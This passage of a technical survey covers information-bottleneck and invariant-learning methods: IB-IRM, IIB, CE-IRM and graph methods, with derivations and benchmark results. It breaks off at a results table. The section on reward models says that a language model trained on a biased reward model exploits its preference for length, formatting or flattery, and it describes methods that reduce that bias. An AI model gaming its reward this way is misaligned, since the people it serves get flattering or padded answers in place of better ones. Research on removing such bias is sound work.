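Computing the variance on data pooled across environments can penalize an invariant rule. Suppose that cows make up 30% of the animals in one environment and 70% in the other, and that a perfect classifier scores every cow 1 and every camel −1. The variance of its scores is 0.84 within each environment but 1 in the pooled data, because the average score differs between the two environments. In Ahuja and colleagues' experiments, the pooled and within-environment versions worked equally well.

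The Gaussian bound is loose for classifiers, whose scores tend to form one cluster per class. If the scores lie uniformly within 0.1 of either −1 or 1, their differential entropy is −1.32 bits, while a Gaussian with the same variance has 2.05 bits. Nearly all the variance comes from the distance between the clusters, which the classifier needs. Kirsch and colleagues tried penalizing the variance within each class, which doesn't penalize that distance, but this did worse than penalizing the variance pooled across classes. They suspect that a batch of 128 images, about 13 per class, was too small to estimate the within-class variances well, and a larger batch helped.

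### The algorithm

One training step of IB-IRM goes as follows:

1. Draw a batch of examples from each training environment and run them through the network.
2. Compute the average loss in each environment.
3. Compute the IRMv1 penalty in each environment.
4. Pool the activations of the chosen layer over all environments, compute the variance of each unit, and add up the variances.
5. Add the losses, $\lambda$ times the IRMv1 penalties and $\gamma$ times the variance, and update the weights to reduce the total.

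The theorems concern the entropy of the final score, but Ahuja and colleagues found the penalty much more effective when applied to the penultimate layer than to the logits, the raw scores before the network converts them to probabilities. They penalized the penultimate layer for both coloured-digit datasets. For the camera-trap images, they penalized the 2,048 features from a pretrained network, separately within each environment.

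Summing the variances of a layer's units ignores correlations between them. An exact copy of a unit adds no new information, but it doubles that unit's contribution to the penalty.

The user still has to choose the penalty weights. For the coloured digits, Ahuja and colleagues tried 25 settings per method, with weights between 0.1 and 18,000. This allowed 25 values for the single weight in IB-ERM and in IRM, but only five for each of the two weights in IB-IRM. On COCO, they raised both weights gradually to 1 over the first 200 epochs instead of tuning them.

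### How the penalty speeds up gradient descent

Ahuja and colleagues prove that the variance penalty speeds up the slow decline of the spurious weight in the two-feature example. As before, code the label and both features as −1 or 1, let $p$ be the average probability that the features agree, and use the exponential loss. Let

$$x = w_{inv} + w_{spu}, \qquad y = w_{inv} - w_{spu}.$$

An example has the margin $x$ if its features agree and $y$ if they do not. The scores average zero, so their variance is the mean squared margin, $p x^2 + (1-p) y^2$. The IB-ERM objective therefore splits in two:

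$$p\,\big(e^{-x} + \gamma x^2\big) + (1-p)\,\big(e^{-y} + \gamma y^2\big).$$

Both brackets contain the same function, so both have their minimum at the same point. Setting the derivative to zero gives $e^{-x} = 2\gamma x$, or $x e^x = 1/(2\gamma)$. The solution is $x^* = W_0(1/(2\gamma))$, where $W_0$ is the Lambert function, defined as the inverse of $x \mapsto x e^x$ for non-negative $x$. At the minimum $x = y = x^*$, so

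$$w_{inv} = x^*, \qquad w_{spu} = 0.$$

Continuous gradient descent from zero weights follows

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = 2p\,\big(e^{-x} - 2\gamma x\big), \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = 2(1-p)\,\big(e^{-y} - 2\gamma y\big).$$

The common examples, where shape and background agree, push $x$ up quickly, while $y$ grows more slowly. The spurious weight is $(x-y)/2$. Without the penalty, both margins grow forever, and the gap between them shrinks only relative to their size. With the penalty, $x$ stops at $x^*$ and $y$ catches up.

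The theorem states that IB-ERM brings the ratio $|w_{spu}/w_{inv}|$ down to $\epsilon$ within a time of

$$\frac{W_0(1/(2\gamma))}{2(1-p)\,\epsilon},$$

and gives a lower bound on the ratio for ERM at that time. For $p = 0.9$, $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $\gamma = 0.58$, the Lambert function is 0.515 and the time is 2,575. The formula for ERM then gives a ratio of at least 0.108, slightly more than the 0.09 printed in the paper. Solving the ERM equations exactly gives 0.15.

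The advantage is much greater than these bounds suggest. Near the minimum, the distance between $y$ and $x^*$ shrinks exponentially, at a rate of $2(1-p)(e^{-x^*} + 2\gamma)$, or about 0.35 per unit of time. IB-ERM therefore reaches a ratio of 0.001 at about $t = 17$, when the ratio for ERM is still 0.40.

The bound fails if $\gamma$ is very small, because the proof drops the factor $e^{-x^*} + 2\gamma$ from the rate. With $\gamma = 10^{-6}$, $p = 0.9$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, under the theorem the ratio should reach 0.1 by about $t = 537$, but the penalty has had little effect by then and the ratio is about 0.19.

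The theorem covers only the variance penalty, and Ahuja and colleagues leave convergence with both penalties to future work. The two penalties can conflict on the output layer. The IRMv1 gradient is zero when rescaling the scores would not lower the risk, but the variance penalty keeps the scores smaller than that. At the minimum above, the gradient is −0.31 in every environment, although the classifier uses only the invariant feature.

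### A penalty on squared logits

In this example the variance penalty limits the size of the logits and does not measure how many values the score takes. This makes the best classifier underconfident. With the logistic loss and $\gamma = 0.58$, it gives the correct label a probability of only 0.59, even though the labels contain no noise.

A penalty on the size of the weights leaves the rare examples with a smaller margin than the common ones, because the rare examples contribute only a tenth of the loss. If $\gamma(w_{inv}^2 + w_{spu}^2)$ replaces the variance, with the same $\gamma$ and $p$, the minimum is at $w_{inv} = 0.44$ and $w_{spu} = 0.30$. With the variance penalty, the rare examples also count for only a tenth in the variance, so their frequency cancels out and all examples end up with the same margin.

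The variance depends only on the scores, so it does not matter how the input mixes the features. In the earlier mixing example, the maximum-margin classifier was $2X_1$, which keeps some of the spurious feature. IB-ERM instead yields a multiple of $X_1 - 5X_2$, which cancels the spurious feature.

Part of the proof for fully informative features also carries over to the variance. That proof assumed $Z_{spu} = A Z_{inv} + W$ and split the score into $U$, which depends only on the invariant features, and independent noise $V$ with mean zero. Dropping $V$ lowers the variance, because

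$$\mathrm{Var}(U+V) = \mathrm{Var}(U) + \mathrm{Var}(V).$$

It does not raise the risk either. For a convex loss, such as the logistic loss, Jensen's inequality gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(U+V,\,Y)] \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}[\ell(U,\,Y)].$$

Under this assumption, no minimizer of the IB-ERM objective puts weight on the spurious features. The argument does not require bounds on the length of the weights, because the loss prevents the score from shrinking to zero. However, a minimizer may still misclassify a few examples if smaller scores reduce the penalty by more than they increase the loss.

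Variance and entropy penalties can also select different classifiers. In the earlier example, the invariant feature is −3, −1, 1 or 3 with equal probability, the label is its sign, and a spurious feature of −1 or 1 matches the label 90% of the time. Among linear scores with no training errors, the invariant feature alone has the lowest entropy, 2 bits, and any spurious weight adds 0.47 bits. But IB-ERM with the exponential loss and $\gamma = 0.58$ puts a weight of 0.156 on the invariant feature and 0.164 on the spurious one. A classifier that used only the invariant feature would give large scores to examples where its value is 3. Adding the spurious feature raises the scores of most examples where the value is 1 without a large weight on the invariant feature, which makes the margins more even. This classifier makes the same training errors as the squared-error classifier did on these data.

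The difference arises because the assumption $Z_{spu} = A Z_{inv} + W$ fails here. Given $Z_{inv}$, the average of $Z_{spu}$ is 0.8 times the sign of $Z_{inv}$, which is not a linear function of $Z_{inv}$.

### Shrinking a hidden layer

A more basic problem is that a network can shrink the penalty on a hidden layer without changing its predictions. If it halves all the activations in the penultimate layer and doubles the weights of the last layer, the variance falls to a quarter. Repeating this drives the penalty towards zero, whichever features the network uses.

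Kirsch and colleagues demonstrated the problem on MNIST. After every training epoch, they scaled down the outputs of a 128-unit layer and scaled up the next layer's weights to match. The layer's entropy kept falling while the error rate stayed the same, until rounding errors interfered. When they added Gaussian noise of a fixed size to the layer, the error rate rose as the entropy approached zero, because the noise overwhelmed the shrinking signal. They concluded that penalizing entropy is meaningful only with added noise.

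Ahuja and colleagues omit their theory's noise term from the training loss because variance already has a lower bound. That bound keeps the loss from falling without limit but does not prevent the rescaling.

Other parts of the training may. If the loss also includes a penalty $\mu\|w\|^2$ on the weights of the last layer, shrinking the activations makes those weights more expensive. Let $V$ be the variance of the layer. Leaving the earlier layers aside, the cheapest way to scale the two costs

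$$\min_{c>0}\Big(\gamma c^2 V + \frac{\mu\|w\|^2}{c^2}\Big) = 2\sqrt{\gamma\mu V}\,\|w\|,$$

which no further rescaling can reduce. The network for AC-CMNIST had a weight penalty, but the one for CS-CMNIST did not. There, the limited training of 2,000 steps may have kept the network from exploiting the rescaling fully.

Researchers disagree about how well variance stands in for entropy. Ahuja and colleagues defend it by citing the experiments of Kirsch and colleagues, especially those on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and their own successful tests on CS-CMNIST, where the penalized layer has 256 units. Kirsch and colleagues tested penalties on three quantities: the logarithm of the variance, the logarithm of the variance within each class, and the mean squared activation. On the CIFAR-10 image dataset, all three penalties lowered the estimated entropy of a 256-unit layer. The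 squared-activation penalty also made networks more robust to adversarial attacks (small changes to an image that are designed to cause errors), while ordinary weight decay made them less robust.

This evidence supports IB-IRM's penalty only indirectly. The networks had noise in the penalized layer, and when Kirsch and colleagues removed it, the squared-activation penalty, which is the closest of the three to IB-IRM's, had only a very weak effect. The experiments also did not involve spurious features that change between environments.

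Deng and Jia are more critical. Their method, which uses IB-ERM as a component, gave unstable results on synthetic data. They blame this on using variance in place of entropy, which they think makes the minimization less accurate. In the examples they discuss, some runs reached zero error, and they believe training did minimize the entropy in those runs. This explanation is plausible, but unlucky starting weights could also explain why only some runs succeeded.

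The two views are compatible. Kirsch and colleagues show that a stronger penalty lowers the entropy of a given network. An invariant learner also needs the classifier with the lowest penalty to be the one with the lowest entropy, and the example with four invariant values shows that this is not always true.

### Encoders that output only the label

Even an exact entropy constraint may not stop a nonlinear encoder from using the background. The proof for linear models works because a linear score that uses the background also varies with it, but a nonlinear encoder can use the background and then remove the resulting variation from its output.

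In the original two-feature example, with features of 0 and 1, two encoders can produce identical outputs on all the training data. One outputs $x_{inv}$. The other computes the earlier score, with weights of 1 and 0.5, but outputs only the resulting label, 0 or 1. Both are correct on every training example, so they have the same entropy, $H(Y) = 1$ bit, and the same variance, risk and IRMv1 gradient in every environment. No penalty on the outputs can distinguish them, however many training examples there are, but only the second encoder fails when the spurious feature is 3 at test time.

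This argument follows from the definitions, not from an experiment, but a theorem in Kudo's paper on label smoothing points the same way. Suppose that no training input occurs with two different labels, and that the model is flexible enough to produce any predictions on the training data. If $T$ is the predicted label, every model that minimizes the ordinary cross-entropy loss satisfies

$$I(X;T) = I(T;Y) = H(Y)$$

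on the training data. Ordinary training, taken to its optimum, has then already compressed the output as far as it can go without losing information about the label. An entropy constraint on the output has nothing left to remove, whether the model relies on the animal or on the field behind it.

Real networks may not reach this limit in their hidden layers. Kudo notes that a model could in principle keep redundant information in its inner layers while compressing its output. A penalty on the penultimate layer could then remove that information, which may help explain why the penalty worked better there. But a sufficiently flexible encoder could reduce the penultimate layer to one point per class. Any remaining preference for the animal over the background would then have to come from the architecture and the course of training.

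Ahuja and colleagues limit their theory to linear models and leave nonlinear mixing to future work, though they believe that several of their results extend to piecewise linear mixing. For the nonlinear case, they suggest first recovering the underlying features from the input, then training a linear model that relies only on the invariant ones. Their method covers the second step. The first is a problem in nonlinear independent component analysis, which tries to recover hidden variables from a nonlinear mixture, and the best existing methods need strong assumptions about how those variables depend on one another. Keeping the two steps separate would avoid the problem of the second encoder, because a linear model on fixed features cannot erase the trace of the background. Training the whole network at once, as in their image experiments, does not prevent this problem.

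## Other ways of limiting information in invariant learning

IB-IRM combines an entropy constraint with the requirement that one classifier be optimal in every environment. Other methods change the entropy constraint, the invariance constraint, or both. Some compress a random code instead of a deterministic output. Others compress only the part of a representation that the label does not explain, or limit how much information a prediction contains about a specified cue, such as the length of a text. Methods that work without environment labels also need a substitute for the invariance constraint.

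### The variational bottleneck

The variational information bottleneck, which Alemi and colleagues introduced in 2017, is a trainable version of the trade-off that Tishby and colleagues described. For each input $x$, the encoder outputs the mean and covariance of a Gaussian distribution, and the network draws a random code $z$ from it. The classifier sees only this code. Computing $I(X;Z)$ exactly would require the distribution of codes over all inputs, so one replaces that with a simple reference distribution $r(z)$, which gives an upper bound:

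$$I(X;Z) \leq \mathbb{E}_x\, \mathrm{KL}\big(p(z \mid x)\,\|\,r(z)\big).$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero only if they are the same.

Unlike the variance penalty on a hidden layer, this penalty does not reward a network for shrinking its activations. Suppose that the codes for cows and camels have means of 1 and −1 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and that $r$ is a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. The penalty is then 3.3 bits. Shrinking the means and the standard deviation by a factor of 100 leaves the information in the code unchanged but raises the penalty to 9.2 bits. The bound is also loose, since a code that only separates two animals carries about 1 bit.

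*Learning to Learn with Variational Information Bottleneck for Domain Generalization* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2020) applied this idea to several environments a year before IB-IRM. At each training step, its method, MetaVIB, holds out one environment to simulate testing on a new one. The reference distribution for a cow photograph from that environment comes from the codes of cows in the other environments, so the KL term pulls the codes for each class together across environments. Du and colleagues point out that an ordinary bottleneck compresses the input but doesn't necessarily make the representation invariant.

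### The Invariant Information Bottleneck

Li, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *Invariant Information Bottleneck for Domain Generalization*, expressed both prediction and invariance as mutual information. Their method, IIB, maximizes

$$I(Z;Y) - \lambda\, I(Y;D \mid Z) - \beta\, I(X;Z),$$

where $Z$ is the representation, in the form of a random code, and $D$ says which environment an example comes from. The term $I(Z;Y)$ rewards a representation that predicts the label, and $I(X;Z)$ is the total information that it keeps about the input. The invariance term, $I(Y;D \mid Z)$, measures what the environment still reveals about the label once the representation is known. If it is zero, the whole distribution of the label given the representation is the same in every training environment, and not just its mean.

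Unlike the invariance term, some earlier methods required the representation itself to be independent of the environment. They would penalize the use of an animal's shape if cows were more common in one country than in another.

For the prediction and compression terms, IIB uses the variational bounds:

$$I(Z;Y) - \beta I(Z;X) \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}[\log q(y \mid z)] - \beta\, \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{p(z \mid x)}{r(z)}\right].$$

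Here $q$ is the classifier, so the first term on the right is the negative of the usual cross-entropy loss. For the invariance term, IIB trains a second classifier that sees the environment as well as the code. Since

$$I(Y;D \mid Z) = H(Y \mid Z) - H(Y \mid D,Z),$$

the difference between the two classifiers' lowest losses estimates the information that the environment adds. This works only if both classifiers are close to their optimum. If the second one is poorly trained, a representation can look more invariant than it is.

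The invariance term can be very small. On AC-CMNIST, it is about 0.012 bits for a representation that keeps both the digit's class (low or high) and the colour, because the colour's accuracy changes only from 80% to 90%. Dropping the colour raises the loss by 0.30 bits, so the weight $\lambda$ has to exceed about 24 before the digit alone gives the better objective. Li, Shen and colleagues searched values from 1 to 100.

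The compression term is meant to address two failures of IRM. One involves pseudo-invariant features, which are combinations of spurious features that look invariant in the training environments. Suppose the label y is −1 or 1, and two spurious features equal y and 3y plus noise in one training environment, and 3y and y plus noise in the other. Their sum is 4y plus noise in both, so the invariance constraint allows it. In a third environment, both features could equal −2y plus noise, and the sum would then point to the wrong label. More training environments help, but in the linear case each one rules out only about one spurious feature.

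The other failure comes from geometric skews, which Nagarajan and colleagues described. A maximum-margin classifier needs larger weights to separate more examples. It can keep them small by using the background to classify most photographs, where background and animal agree, and the invariant features only for the exceptions.

Li, Shen and colleagues argue that compression removes both kinds of feature because adding a feature to a representation cannot lower $I(X;Z)$. The argument works if the invariant features predict the label well enough on their own. If each feature in the example above has independent Gaussian noise with variance 1, the sum identifies the label 99.8% of the time. If an invariant feature is right only 75% of the time, a small compression penalty would not remove the sum.

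On the ten-class CS-CMNIST, IIB reached 74.2% accuracy, against 71.8% for IB-IRM and 58.0% for IRM. The standard deviation of IIB's result was 4.8 points, so its lead over IB-IRM is weak evidence that it is the better method. In a test of geometric skews, Li, Shen and colleagues drew coloured lines on CIFAR-10 photographs. Each class had its own pattern of lines, which appeared on about half of its training images. The test images had no lines. IIB scored 71.0%, IB-ERM 69.7%, IB-IRM 65.8%, ERM 65.6% and IRM 42.7%.

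They also ran IIB on seven datasets from DomainBed, a standard collection of multi-environment tests, and chose its settings by holding out one training environment at a time. IIB averaged 64.9% accuracy, compared with 63.2% for ERM, 62.0% for IRM and 64.0% for the best of the 13 rival methods, and it scored highest on three datasets. Its accuracy depended heavily on $\beta$. On rotated digits, with $\lambda = 100$ and a nonlinear classifier, raising $\beta$ from 0.0001 to 0.001 lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 63.2%.

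### Compressing only what the label does not explain

A representation has to vary with the label to be useful, so a penalty on its total entropy also penalizes useful variation. Nguyen, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Conditional Entropy Minimization Principle for Learning Domain Invariant Representation Features*, penalize $H(Z \mid Y)$ instead, the entropy that remains once the label is known. This is a special case of the deterministic information bottleneck, which minimizes

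$$H(Z) - \theta\, I(Y;Z).$$

When $\theta = 1$, this equals $H(Z \mid Y)$ by the definition of mutual information, and one bit of compression counts as much as one bit of information about the label.

The example with two binary features shows the difference when the spurious feature matches the label 90% of the time.

| Features kept | $H(Z)$ | $H(Z \mid Y)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 1.47 bits | 0.47 bits |
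| Invariant only | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Spurious only | 1 bit | 0.47 bits |
| Neither | 0 bits | 0 bits |

Conditional entropy distinguishes the invariant feature from the spurious one, but total entropy does not. An empty representation also has zero conditional entropy, so the loss still has to reward prediction.

Nguyen and colleagues add $\beta H(Z \mid Y)$ to the IRMv1 loss and call the method CE-IRM. Because

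$$H(Z \mid Y) = H(Z) + H(Y \mid Z) - H(Y)$$

and $H(Y)$ is fixed by the data, the result is the IB-IRM loss plus $\beta H(Y \mid Z)$, an extra reward for predicting the label. If the ordinary risk is also a cross-entropy, prediction has a total weight of about $1+\beta$ and compression a weight of $\beta$. Raising $\beta$ therefore never makes compression count for more than prediction, as it can in IB-IRM. MetaVIB has a similar effect. Its reference distribution depends on the class, so its KL term limits $I(X;Z \mid Y)$, which equals $H(Z \mid Y)$ for a deterministic encoder.

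Nguyen and colleagues prove that a suitable limit on conditional entropy recovers the invariant feature exactly, under four assumptions:

- Given the label, the invariant feature $Z_{inv}$ and the spurious feature $Z_{sp}$ are independent.
- The invariant feature has the lower conditional entropy: $H(Z_{inv} \mid Y) < H(Z_{sp} \mid Y)$.
- The learned feature is a linear mixture, $Z = aZ_{inv} + bZ_{sp}$, and all three have a variance of 1 given the label.
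- The invariant learner returns such a mixture whatever the entropy limit.

Independence and equal variances imply that $a^2 + b^2 = 1$. A standard inequality for sums of independent variables then gives

$$H(Z \mid Y) \geq H(Z_{inv} \mid Y) + b^2\big(H(Z_{sp} \mid Y) - H(Z_{inv} \mid Y)\big).$$

The expression in brackets is positive by assumption, so the entropy can reach its minimum, $H(Z_{inv} \mid Y)$, only if $b = 0$.

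The assumption about entropy is harder to justify than it looks. Nguyen and colleagues interpret it to mean that invariant features cluster more tightly within each class. But they also assume equal variances, so any difference in entropy must come from the shape of the distributions. Minimizing the conditional entropy would select the background if, within each class, the invariant feature is Gaussian (2.05 bits) and the background is uniform (1.79 bits).

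The independence assumption also fails for some fully informative data. Suppose the background depends on the animal and a quarter of the labels are wrong. Among photographs labelled "cow", the mislabelled camels mostly stand on sand, so animal and background are still linked.

On CS-CMNIST, where the label determines the digit and the colour does not depend on the handwriting, CE-IRM reached 85.7% accuracy, against 71.8% for IB-IRM. On AC-CMNIST, CE-IRM scored 17.5%, about the same as ERM's 17.2%. The colour in AC-CMNIST has a lower conditional entropy (0.47 or 0.72 bits, depending on the training environment) than the digit's class (0.81 bits), which is the opposite of what the theorem requires.

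| Method | What it compresses | What it holds the same across environments | A main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| IB-IRM | The output's entropy | The best classifier | Test values of the invariant features also occur in training |
| MetaVIB | Each code, relative to codes of its class | The codes within each class | A held-out training environment resembles a new one |
| IIB | Information about the input | The label's distribution, given the code | The label and the environment both affect the spurious feature |
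| CE-IRM | Entropy given the label | The best classifier | The invariant feature has the lower entropy given the label |

### Graphs without environment labels

All four methods require a label for the environment each training example comes from. These labels are often unavailable for graphs, such as molecules with atoms as nodes and chemical bonds as edges. A small group of atoms may determine a molecule's property, while the scaffold around it is a spurious feature. But sorting molecules into meaningful environments takes expert knowledge.

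*Learning Causally Invariant Representations for Out-of-Distribution Generalization on Graphs* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) proposed CIGA, a method for both the fully and the partially informative case. In the paper's model, an invariant factor $C$ determines the label, and a spurious factor $S$ depends on the environment and on either $C$ (fully informative) or the label (partially informative). One network selects a subgraph $\hat G_c$, and another predicts the label from this subgraph alone.

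CIGA replaces the comparison between environments with a comparison between graphs that have the same label. If they come from different, unknown environments, they should share the cause of the label but differ in their surroundings. The simpler version of the method solves

$$\max\, I(\hat G_c;Y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat G_c \in \arg\max_{|\hat G_c| \leq s_c} I(\hat G_c;\tilde G_c \mid Y),$$

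where $\tilde G_c$ is the subgraph selected from another graph with the same label, and $s_c$ is a size limit that acts as the bottleneck. If one draws the two graphs independently given the label, the conditional information is zero whatever the network selects. In practice, the work is done by a contrastive loss, which rewards subgraphs for resembling those of their own class more than those of other classes.

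The right size is usually unknown, and without a limit the network could select the whole graph. The second version of CIGA therefore adds a reward for how well the unselected part predicts the label, as long as it predicts no better than the selected part. This encourages the network to leave spurious parts out of the selection.

The graph information bottleneck, GIB, instead looks for a subgraph that maximizes

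$$I(\hat G_c;Y) - I(\hat G_c;G).$$

Chen and colleagues argue that this suits only the fully informative case. In that case, any spurious part adds to the second term but not to the first. In the partially informative case, a spurious part can add to both. The colour and the digit's class in AC-CMNIST each have an entropy of 1 bit, but the colour carries more information about the label, so a bottleneck with room for only one would keep the colour.

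In *Empowering Graph Invariance Learning with Deep Spurious Infomax*, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2024) make a similar objection to GSAT, another graph method based on the bottleneck. They say it discards the invariant part when the spurious part reveals more about the label. CIGA has the same weakness because it assumes that $H(C \mid Y) \leq H(S \mid Y)$. The next table gives test accuracy (%) on synthetic graphs of the partially informative kind with three classes.

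| Strength of the link to the label (invariant, spurious) | ERM | GSAT | CIGA | EQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.7 | 75.7 | 78.1 | 83.2 | 82.8 |
| 0.8, 0.9 | 51.4 | 48.6 | 57.9 | 75.8 |
| 0.7, 0.9 | 42.7 | 36.6 | 43.6 | 72.0 |

GSAT did slightly better than ERM when the invariant link was stronger, even though the data were partially informative. For these methods, the relative strength of the two links seems to matter more than whether the features are fully or partially informative.

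EQuAD, Yao and colleagues' method, starts by maximizing information instead of limiting it. Without using labels, it trains a representation of the whole graph to share as much information as possible with the individual nodes. This representation mostly describes the spurious part of the graph, which is usually larger than the invariant part. EQuAD then measures how well the representation predicts each label and trains a new network whose features are unrelated to those predictions. The method assumes that the spurious part is larger instead of making an assumption about correlations, so it could fail if the invariant part made up most of the graph.

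Chen and colleagues also compared CIGA with GIB and IB-IRM on six real-world datasets. The second version of CIGA averaged 60.9, against 58.3 for IB-IRM, 54.3 for ERM and 47.1 for GIB, which was unstable in training. IB-IRM was at a disadvantage because its environments were random splits of the data. These differed only by chance, so there was almost nothing for the invariance constraint to detect. CIGA also had the best result on a graph version of AC-CMNIST, but its 44.9% was below the roughly 50% expected from guessing.

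*Invariant Graph Learning Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Mao, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduces a related method, InfoIGL. InfoIGL uses an attention filter to give each node and edge a weight, which should be low for spurious parts. It then compares graphs at two levels, pulling each one towards the centre of its class and towards individual graphs with the same label. The journal version appeared on 15 January 2026, according to Frontiers Journals (2026).

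InfoIGL mainly adds this two-level comparison. Its bottleneck is weaker than the title suggests, because the final loss contains a prediction term and the two contrastive terms but nothing that measures or limits the information passing through the filter. Mao and colleagues also assume that $I(Y;Z_{spu} \mid Z_{inv}) = 0$, the fully informative case, so their theory is narrower than CIGA's.

They report gains of 12.22% over the strongest rival on synthetic graphs whose size changes at test time, and 9.82% on a molecular dataset with a similar shift. On the synthetic graphs, the filter and the contrastive terms each did worse than ERM when used alone, so the gain came from combining them. This is some evidence that the filter helps even without an explicit limit.

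### Reward models and named cues

Reward models score a language model's answers and are usually trained on pairs in which people have marked the better answer. They can learn to favour length, formatting or flattery over quality, and a language model trained on their scores will then exploit that preference. InfoRM, an earlier method, applies a general bottleneck to the reward model's internal representation. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025) argue in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* that this bottleneck cannot guarantee the removal of a particular cue, because nothing in the objective refers to it.

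Their own method, DIR, requires someone to name the cue and label it in the training data. For length, the label $B$ records which of the two answers is longer. If $P$ is the predicted preference and $X$ contains the prompt and both answers, DIR maximizes

$$I(P;X) - \lambda\, I(P;B).$$

The ordinary training loss handles the first term. For the second, a small classifier predicts the cue from the reward model's last hidden layer. The penalty compares the classifier's success on correct pairs of hidden states and cues with its success on mismatched pairs. If the classifier is accurate, this gives an upper bound on the hidden layer's information about the cue.

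DIR thus requires independence from the named cue instead of invariance, and uses cue labels instead of environment labels. Its requirement is stricter in one respect. If the better answer were also the longer one in 80% of pairs, a perfect reward model's judgements would carry 0.28 bits of information about which answer is longer, and DIR would penalize the model. An invariance constraint would not penalize it, as long as its judgements were equally reliable in every environment.

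In the length experiment, DIR lowered the correlation between reward and length only from 0.533 to 0.468. Li, Cheng and colleagues then used the reward models to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. With DIR, the language model averaged 66.2% on nine benchmarks, against 62.8% with InfoRM, and its answers on a separate test averaged 679 tokens instead of 754. In the reward models' training data, the preferred examples were shorter on average than the rejected ones. The preference for length may therefore come partly from the pretrained model rather than from a spurious correlation in the training pairs.

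To test for flattery, they inserted "Yes, you are right." into some of the training answers, then added it to the worse answers at test time. In the hardest setting, the phrase affected 80% of the training data and appeared in the preferred answer 70% of the time. DIR picked the better answer in 86.2% of test pairs, InfoRM in 84.0% and an ordinary reward model in 79.7%. InfoRM's general compression therefore achieved much of the benefit without a label for the cue, and it beat DIR in one of the nine settings of this test.

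A penalty on a specified cue can use correlation instead of mutual information. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trains a separate model to predict the reward from length, and penalizes the correlation between that prediction and the actual reward. Training alternates between the two models every eight steps.

Both approaches require someone to know which cue to label. *Refining the Information Bottleneck via Adversarial Information Separation* (2026) considers scientific data in which each experiment uses a single setup, so there are no environments to compare. It replaces statistical compression with adversarial training, in which discriminators help separate useful features from noise. It also adds a mechanism at each layer to recover subtle features that the separation would otherwise discard.

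## What the experiments show

Ahuja and colleagues compared ERM, IRM, IB-ERM and IB-IRM on six small linear problems and four image datasets. Their theory implies that the entropy constraint should help when the invariant features are fully informative, and the IRM constraint when they are only partially informative. Most of the results fit this pattern. But IB-IRM, which they recommend when it is unclear which case applies, sometimes did much worse than IB-ERM, and other researchers have found few gains over ERM.

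### The linear unit tests

In *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery*, Aubin, Słowik and colleagues (2021) proposed the linear problems as a precise check on which invariances a method can find. Each problem has five invariant features, five spurious features and 10,000 training points per environment.

- **Example 1** is a regression problem of the partially informative kind. The invariant features cause the label, and the label causes the spurious features.
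- **Example 2** imitates the cow-and-camel photographs and is fully informative. The animal features determine the label, and the background matches the animal in 95%, 97% and 99% of cases in the first three environments. The background features are 100 times as large as the animal features.
- **Example 3** is a partially informative classification problem. The invariant features of the two classes lie close together, in the same position in every environment. The spurious features lie far apart, but in a different random direction in each environment.

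Each example also has a scrambled version, in which a fixed random rotation mixes the features. Aubin and colleagues shuffle the spurious features across data points in the test set, so a model that relies on those features makes errors.

Ahuja and colleagues trained linear models and followed the same protocol. They tried 20 random settings per method, kept the one with the lowest error on held-out data from the training environments, and repeated the procedure on 50 fresh datasets. The table gives the average squared error for Example 1 and the share of labels predicted incorrectly for the others. The oracle is a model trained on data in which the spurious features are shuffled.

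| Problem | Environments | ERM | IB-ERM | IRM | IB-IRM | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | 3 | 13.36 | 12.96 | 11.15 | 11.68 | 10.42 |
| Example 2 | 3 | 0.42 | 0.00 | 0.45 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Example 3 | 3 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.01 |
| Example 1 | 6 | 33.74 | 32.03 | 23.04 | 25.66 | 22.21 |
| Example 2 | 6 | 0.37 | 0.02 | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.00 |
| Example 3 | 6 | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.01 |

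On Example 1, the IRM penalty brings the error close to the oracle's, while the bottleneck makes little difference. With six environments, the errors vary widely between repeats, with standard deviations of about 40 to 60, because the additional environments can have much noisier labels.

Example 2 is the clearest success for the bottleneck. Aubin and colleagues had found that, with three environments, neither IRMv1 nor two methods that compare gradients between environments beat ERM on this problem. IRM's error on the shuffled data is 0.45, the same as a classifier would have if it used only the background.

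However, Example 2 does not test the theorem about leftover spurious weights. The shuffled test data contain only combinations that also occur in training, if rarely, such as a cow on sand. A classifier that got every training example right would therefore pass the test, even if it gave some weight to the background. ERM fails because it never finishes fitting the training data. A classifier based on the background is wrong on about 3% of the training examples, and correcting those errors takes very large weights on the tiny animal features, which gradient descent is slow to reach. The variance penalty does not discourage large weights, because it depends only on the scores. The result is better evidence that the penalty speeds up learning than that it selects the right classifier from several that fit the training data perfectly.

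With six environments, IB-ERM still nearly solves Example 2, but IB-IRM's error rises to 0.43. In most repeats, probably none of the 20 settings produced a model that learned the animal features, since such a model would have had almost no validation error and the selection procedure would have chosen it. IB-IRM may do worse partly because it has two penalty weights to tune and IB-ERM has only one, but that does not explain why IB-IRM succeeded with three environments and the same number of tries.

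On Example 3 with three environments, all four methods perform close to chance. Separating the classes equally well in all three environments imposes only three conditions on the weights of the five spurious features, so some combination of these features does it, and the invariance constraint cannot exclude that combination. Six environments impose six conditions, which five weights generally cannot meet, and IRM's error falls to 0.14. The error still varies a lot between datasets, with a standard deviation of 0.18.

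Ahuja and colleagues also ran an ablation on the six-environment problems, switching each penalty on and off. The IRM penalty alone helped most on Example 1, and the bottleneck helped most on Example 2. They report that both penalties help on Example 3. Each lowered the error there when used alone, but the two together did no better than the IRM penalty by itself.

### Coloured digits

The next table gives test accuracy on the image datasets in percent, with standard deviations.

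| Dataset | Runs | ERM | IB-ERM | IRM | IB-IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CS-CMNIST | 5 | 60.3 ± 1.2 | 71.8 ± 0.7 | 61.5 ± 1.5 | 71.8 ± 0.7 |
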